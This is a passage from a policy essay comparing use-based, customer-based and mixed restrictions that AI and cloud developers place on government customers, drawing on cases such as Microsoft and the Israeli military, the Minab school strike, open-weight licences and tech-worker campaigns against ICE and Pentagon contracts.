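According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company then invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This is a sensible way to act on indirect evidence, since the customer knows what is in its files. It is less fair to a customer that is legally barred from explaining, as a military unit may be.

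The sanction was use-based. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions but kept providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity. The sanction probably had little effect on the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

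The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objected that Microsoft had closed the case without anyone examining the data. Microsoft has a serious reason for not examining it, because if it opened a ministry's files over a newspaper article, a hospital or a law firm could not be sure that its own files were private. A contract could let an independent auditor inspect a customer's files after a credible allegation. Governments that do secret work might refuse this term, and Microsoft would then have to decide whether to sell to them without it.

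Microsoft has since begun changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and it plans to reconsider existing contracts when circumstances change. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These measures make sense for a company that has promised not to look at its customers' content, because its staff often know what a project is for.

### The school strike in Iran

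On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. US Central Command was using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, which used Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets.

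In June, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here".

The Next Web argued that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how a model was used cannot know whether its users followed a rule. Amodei may have meant that Maven's normal procedure requires a person to approve each strike. That would be some evidence, but it would not show what happened on the day. He could have said that Anthropic had no sign of a breach and no way to look for one.

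Confirming that a human made the decision would not establish how carefully anyone had checked the target. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so this average does not show how long each review took. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that such speed could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". To learn how carefully the target was checked, an investigator would need the military's records of who approved it and what they had looked at. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

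### How many developers disclose their enforcement?

In 2023, only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any reason when they enforced them, according to Klyman. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index has newer figures in a different form. The 13 companies it scored averaged 69% on acceptable use policies, but that includes full marks for stating who may use a model and for what. They earned only about 19 of the 39 points for explaining how they enforce the policy, how often they do so and how the rules vary by region.

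Disclosure of this kind does not show whether enforcement works. For that, a developer would have to publish how many of its flags were correct, which its staff could estimate by checking a random sample. The number of missed breaches is much harder to estimate. In the invented example, the detector misses 10 breaches by ordinary customers, among almost 990,000 unflagged requests. Staff would have to read about 99,000 of those requests, on average, to find one breach. Nearly all the conversations they read would belong to innocent people, which is a strong reason not to do it.

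### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model receives no requests to classify and has no account to suspend. It has to rely on the licence unless a public product, a research paper or a journalist reveals a breach, as when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model.

A user who loses their Llama licence for breaking Meta's rules must stop using the model and delete it. The licence also contains an indemnity, which requires users to cover claims that other people bring against Meta over the users' own use of Llama. If a start-up's Llama chatbot defamed a dentist who then sued Meta, the start-up would have to pay. This gives an established company a reason to check its own conduct, but it has little effect on an anonymous scammer, whom Meta would first have to find. Klyman argues that such clauses shift responsibility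 from developers to users, who are often badly placed to control what a model produces.

Other developers use Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, change and share a model free of charge, but they forbid a list of uses and require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions. The coding model StarCoder 2 has an OpenRAIL licence that prohibits, among other things, using the model to post content online automatically.

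The restrictions may weaken as the model is passed on. Suppose a laboratory releases a model under an OpenRAIL licence, a software firm adapts it, and one of the firm's clients uses the result for a forbidden purpose. Klyman cites a legal argument that the firm has no duty to act against its client and that the laboratory cannot sue the client directly. When he wrote in 2024, no court had tested these licences, and he expected few people to be paid to enforce them.

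He also found that open-weight developers prohibited slightly more uses on average than closed ones, 24.5 against 20, partly because many open-weight developers reuse the standard RAIL list. He also suggested that a ban burdens a developer less when the developer cannot enforce it against individual users.

Some developers release models without any such restrictions, as they must if they want to call them open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, rules out customer-based restrictions in its fifth criterion, which bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, and use-based restrictions in its sixth, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour such as business or genetic research.

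| Licence | Restricts uses? | Restricts customers? | Meets both criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes, including military use | Yes, including very large companies and companies based in the EU | No |
| OpenRAIL | Yes | No | No |
| Apache 2.0, used for Qwen | No | No | Yes |

The criteria rule out even restrictions that most people would support. A licence that barred only torturers would fail the fifth criterion, and one that barred only torture would fail the sixth. In return, software developers can use hundreds of open-source components in a program without checking whether each one's licence permits what the program does. Users must still obey the law, including export controls. In its notes on the definition, the Open Source Initiative says that a licence may remind users of export restrictions but may not make them terms of the licence.

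## What does each design gain and lose?

A developer that releases a model without restrictions has nothing to enforce, but gives up any contractual power over how people use the model. Most developers want some of that power. To enforce a use-based restriction, they have to find out what customers are doing with the model. With a customer-based restriction, they turn away a customer's harmless work along with the harmful work.

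| | Use-based | Customer-based | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless work lost | Work that resembles a banned use | All of the excluded customer's harmless work | Harmless work within the named combination |
| Harmful work let through | Whatever the developer fails to detect | Anything harmful that other customers do | Undetected breaches, and the same use by everyone else |
| Ease of checking | Hard, because purpose is rarely visible | Easier for location than for ownership | Needs both checks, but on fewer customers |
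| Ease of evasion | Hide the purpose or split up the task | Use a subsidiary, a reseller or a false identity | Any of these, or hire a contractor |
| Predictability | Low for borderline tasks | High, until the customer gets a new owner | Depends on how clearly the rule defines both parts |
| Equal treatment | One rule for all, though large customers can negotiate | Unequal by design | Unequal for one use only |
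| Revenue lost | Sales for the banned use, sometimes the whole contract | All sales to the customer | Sales of one use to one group |
| Political pressure | From customers who want the use | From governments and campaigners who want names added or removed | From both, over one group |

Broadly worded use-based restrictions can block a lot of harmless work. Klyman gives the example of Meta's policy for Llama 2, which banned operating heavy machinery as a dangerous activity. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands would plausibly have broken this rule. Bans on content about illegal drugs can also obstruct charities that teach people with addictions how to reduce the dangers of drug use.

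Checking uses also costs innocent customers some privacy, whereas a developer can check where a company has its headquarters without reading any conversations.

A use-based restriction treats customers equally only if everyone gets the same terms. A bank might negotiate an exception that a freelance accountant could not ask for.

Both kinds of restriction can cost more revenue than they first appear to. Klyman suggests that a cautious legal department may choose a model with no use restrictions even if the company plans no prohibited uses. A customer that objects strongly to a ban on one use may take all its business elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

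### A worked example

An invented example shows when serving a customer under a use-based restriction is better than refusing the customer altogether. Suppose a government agency wants a model for 100 tasks. Ninety are backend tasks that each bring the public 1 unit of benefit, and the other ten are restricted tasks that each do 20 units of harm.

If the developer refuses the agency, the score is zero. If it serves the agency without any restriction, the score is 90 − 200 = −110. If it serves the agency under a use-based restriction that prevents a share *p* of the restricted tasks, the score is:

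90 − 200(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 110

The score is above zero when *p* is more than 0.55, so serving the agency is better than refusing it if the restriction prevents more than 55% of the restricted tasks. Preventing six of the ten tasks gives a score of +10, and preventing five gives −10.

The threshold depends heavily on how many of the customer's tasks are restricted. If only one of the 100 tasks were restricted, serving the agency would be better even if the restriction never worked, because 99 units of benefit outweigh 20 of harm. If 80 were restricted, the restriction would have to prevent almost 99% of them.

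A mixed restriction can improve the result. Suppose the developer's general ban prevents only half of the restricted tasks, because some of them look like ordinary summaries. If the developer also refuses this agency 15 backend tasks easily confused with the restricted ones, it prevents 80% of the harm. The score rises from −10 to 75 − 40 = 35, even though the agency loses some harmless help.

The backend help may do indirect harm by freeing staff and money for other work. If each unit of help frees resources that do 0.3 units of harm, the net benefit of the 90 tasks falls to 63, and the threshold rises to 68.5%.

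Refusal may also fail to prevent any harm. If the agency would certainly buy the same service from a rival with no restrictions, refusing leads to the same −110 as serving it without restrictions. In that case, any use-based restriction that prevents even one harmful task is better than refusal. The table shows how much of the restricted work the developer would have to prevent for serving the agency to be better than refusing.

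| Harm from freed resources, per unit of help | No other supplier | Even chance of an unrestricted rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 55% | More than 27.5% |
| 0.3 | More than 68.5% | More than about 34% |
| 0.6 | More than 82% | More than 41% |
| 1 | Never better | More than 50% |

The table covers only the case where the agency buys everything from one supplier. The agency could instead keep the first developer for payroll and take the ten restricted tasks to the rival. The score would then be −110 whether the first developer refused the agency or served it under a use-based restriction. So a rival can weaken the case for both designs, as suggested by the Israeli unit's reported plan to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

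A restriction can still do some good in these cases if the rival's model is worse, if switching takes months, or if other developers adopt the same restriction. The example leaves out all three possibilities. A real developer also would not know any of the example's numbers precisely, and the share of breaches prevented would be the hardest to know.

### Does payroll help support everything an agency does?

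The argument about freed resources is that an agency's tasks all draw on the same money and staff. If a model lets an agency run its payroll with six clerks instead of ten, the agency could spend the other four salaries on investigators to track people by hand or on tracking software from another company. The developer could therefore enforce its ban on tracking perfectly and still help the agency do more of it.

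In October 2026, for example, the immigration agency ICE was looking for software to help its attorneys manage a growing load of litigation and investigations (Wilkers 2026, *ICE wants AI to take on more of its legal workload*). Searching and sorting case files would normally be a backend task under Anthropic's policy. But ICE's lawyers argue for deportation in immigration courts, so time saved on files could let them pursue more cases.

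How much difference this makes depends on what is holding the agency back. Faster work on files will speed up deportation cases that are waiting for ICE's lawyers, but it will do much less for cases waiting for immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. Help with payroll affects deportations less directly, because clerks cannot take over an officer's job and Congress often limits money to particular purposes. A developer that takes the argument seriously could therefore refuse to help with the files but agree to help with payroll.

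One reply is that freed resources can also support the necessary work public bodies do. A police department might use the four salaries to investigate murders, and an ICE lawyer with better-organised files might notice that a detained man is a US citizen. In the worked example, if each unit of backend help also freed resources that did 0.2 units of good, the threshold would fall from 55% to 46%.

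Refusing a customer entirely can exclude help in an emergency. In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages. Microsoft says it approved some requests and denied others. If it had refused all Israeli government customers, it would have had to make an exception or turn down the hostage work.

Another reply is that the argument applies equally to suppliers of ordinary goods. Fortune (2025) listed large American companies that supplied ICE with software, hardware and delivery services. Some campaigners accept this consequence. MoveOn's *Tell AT&T*, a petition against extending the phone company's $90.8 million contract with the Department of Homeland Security, argues that ICE cannot carry out its deportation campaign alone, an argument that could also apply to the company that supplies ICE with electricity.

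The argument is more persuasive if it considers how close the help is to the harm. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft publicly endorses, draw such distinctions. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) explains that companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and should address risks directly linked to their operations and business relationships. Storing intercepted phone calls for a military unit is much closer to contributing to abuses than running its payroll. Under the principles, companies should also consider how severe the abuse is, how much influence they have over the customer, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people.

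The legal risk depends on similar distinctions. A letter from international law experts, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, warned Microsoft that its services to Israel's military and other branches of government could make it liable for aiding and abetting atrocity crimes. Such claims are hard to win in US courts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use the same services as everyone else. A developer that builds a special tool for a customer, or knows about a particular abuse, would have a weaker defense.

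Some people object to taking part in harm even if refusing would not prevent it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job in weapons research and knows that a more enthusiastic scientist will take it if he declines. Williams thought George could still have good reason to decline, because the job conflicts with his deepest commitments.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, made a similar choice in October 2026. She first worked there on software for routing electricity through power grids, but resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The worked example cannot represent this kind of objection because it counts only consequences.

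### Campaigns to refuse whole customers

In 2018, Google employees won one of the best-known campaigns against a military contract. They concentrated on a single project, the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analysed drone footage. Thousands signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

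Campaigns against immigration enforcement have asked for more, with less success. In 2019 Microsoft employees demanded that GitHub, the company's code-hosting subsidiary, cancel its contract with ICE. They wrote that the contract made everyone at Microsoft "complicit" in the detention of immigrants (quoted in Fortune, 2019). GitHub kept the contract. In *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE*, Levi (2026) concludes that such campaigns had no effect on corporate policy during President Trump's first term. This conclusion is more credible because Levi is an organiser who supports the campaigns.

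A new round began in January 2026, after immigration agents killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. By 27 January, more than 450 employees of companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had signed an open letter calling on technology companies to cancel their contracts with ICE, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026).

The next month, more than 900 Google employees asked the company to cut ties with the whole Department of Homeland Security, Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) reported. Google declined to comment. The department also includes the Coast Guard and the federal disaster relief agency, so the request, read literally, would have required Google to stop supporting disaster relief as well as immigration enforcement.

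Levi reports that chief executives have an effective answer to these demands. They say the company could lose all its US government business if it cancels an ICE contract. He doubts this is true but thinks it influences their decisions. He therefore suggests that employees ask their companies to drop private contractors such as Palantir, which they can refuse without directly provoking the government. He also considers it a victory that the small airline Avelo dropped its ICE contract in January 2026.

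Some employees have argued that use-based restrictions are not enough. Staff at Thomson Reuters, which sells data as well as news, asked the company to explain how it oversees Homeland Security's use of its tools. They were particularly worried about licence plate records. According to Poynter, they wrote in a letter that access to these records enables large-scale inference of people's locations "even when governed by policy".

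More than 600 Google employees made a similar argument in April 2026 against a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They asked Google to reject classified work, saying the company had no way to enforce limits on it. They were asking for a mixed restriction, because Google could have continued its unclassified work for the same customer.

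Google signed the contract anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. About a thousand people eventually signed the letter. A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened employees' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms. By then it had much more military business to protect. The Next Web reported that it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had deployed its Gemini models to 3 million Pentagon personnel.

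OpenAI conceded more over its own Pentagon agreement. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI tightened its limits on surveillance but kept the Pentagon as a customer.

Microsoft's response to campaigns over Gaza was also limited to particular uses. Activists, including employees, demanded a "digital arms embargo" and an end to all contracts with Israel, according to Arab News' *Rights groups, activists urge Microsoft to cut all military ties with Israel* (2025). Human Rights Watch and five other organisations made a more conditional request, asking Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities, suspend services that contributed to abuses, and end the relationship in those cases.

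Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the defence ministry. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli business left. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (Deeplinks, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the departure as a sign of accountability, but acknowledged that it had to infer the departure's connection to the investigation.

In most of these cases, companies that gave way kept the customer but dropped a project or tightened a restriction. Large and dramatic campaigns get more news coverage, so these examples do not show how often campaigns succeed. But they suggest that evidence of a particular misuse, such as the Guardian's report on intercepted calls, gives employees more leverage than a general objection to the customer.

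### Should suppliers serve every lawful customer?

The case against these campaigns is that private companies should not punish customers for doing lawful things. A company that refuses to serve ICE because its employees oppose deportation could later refuse to serve an abortion clinic or a trade union because its new owners oppose abortion or unions. Klyman adds that developers write their policies without input from users.

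Americans have had a similar argument about banks for more than a decade. "Debanking" means closing or refusing an account, and critics use the word mainly when they suspect a political motive. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that handled payments for businesses it considered prone to fraud, such as payday lenders. Critics said it pushed banks to drop entire lawful industries, and the department ended it in 2017.

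In January 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, finalised a rule that would have required the largest banks to assess customers individually instead of excluding whole industries. It shelved the rule two weeks later. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business activities.

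The debate overlaps with campaigns against ICE. In 2019 JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America said they would stop financing private prison companies, which run many immigration detention centres. Activists saw the banks' decisions as a refusal to profit from abuse, while the companies' supporters saw them as discrimination against a lawful industry. Levi describes a current campaign against Citizens Bank for lending to two of these companies.

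Banks reply that many closures have nothing to do with politics. They face heavy penalties for handling criminals' money, and the law forbids them to tell customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction. A customer whose account was closed because of legal risk may therefore blame prejudice. AI developers that close accounts over suspected misuse can leave the same impression, particularly if they give no reasons.

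The comparison with banks has limits. Banks receive public support, including deposit insurance, and a person without an account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent. A company that loses access to one AI model can usually buy another or download one. US law also generally lets businesses choose their customers, as long as they do not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. Smith relied on this freedom when he told Microsoft's staff that the company, like any other, decides what to offer its customers.

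The case for equal access will become stronger if businesses come to depend on a few leading models. It is already fairly strong for small customers such as the Dublin dental-booking firm that Anthropic excludes because of its owner. It is weaker for government agencies, because an army can build its own systems or offer a rival developer a large contract, and it has far more power over its suppliers than a payday lender has over a bank.

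A duty to serve lawful customers could still allow use-based restrictions. A developer could accept every police department as a customer and still refuse to sell any of them predictive policing. But Trump's banking order also protects lawful business activities, and a similar rule for AI could require developers to help with any legal use. Such a requirement would resemble an "all lawful purposes" clause that applied to every customer.

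### Where each design works better

A use-based restriction works best when most of the customer's work is harmless and the developer can see enough of it to catch serious breaches. For example, a city police department that uses a model through the developer's own cloud can get help with payroll and translation, and the developer can investigate if officers start asking the model to track people. It also helps if the harm from a breach is limited and reversible, because the developer will probably miss some breaches before it notices a pattern.

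Refusing the customer is better when a single missed breach could be disastrous. In the worked example, if each restricted task did 10,000 units of harm instead of 20, a use restriction would have to prevent more than 99.9% of those tasks. Few developers could promise that for a laboratory suspected of working on biological weapons. Refusal also makes sense when the customer could misuse almost any output, as a rival laboratory could. But in both cases the developer needs good evidence about who the customer is. Refusal also achieves little if the customer can easily return through a reseller.

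Mixed restrictions suit uses, such as writing exploits, that are acceptable from some customers but dangerous from others. They are practical when few customers want such a use, because the developer can check each one. They work less well when a customer in the named group can hire somebody outside it, unless the rule also covers contractors, as Microsoft's facial recognition ban did.

A developer can revise its choice after the contract begins. It could supply ICE with software for searching case files on condition that an independent auditor can inspect how the agency uses it. If the audits found lawyers using the software to compile lists of people to arrest, the developer could withdraw that function or end the contract. If ICE refused the audits, the developer would have little reason to believe that its restriction prevented even 55% of the harmful work.
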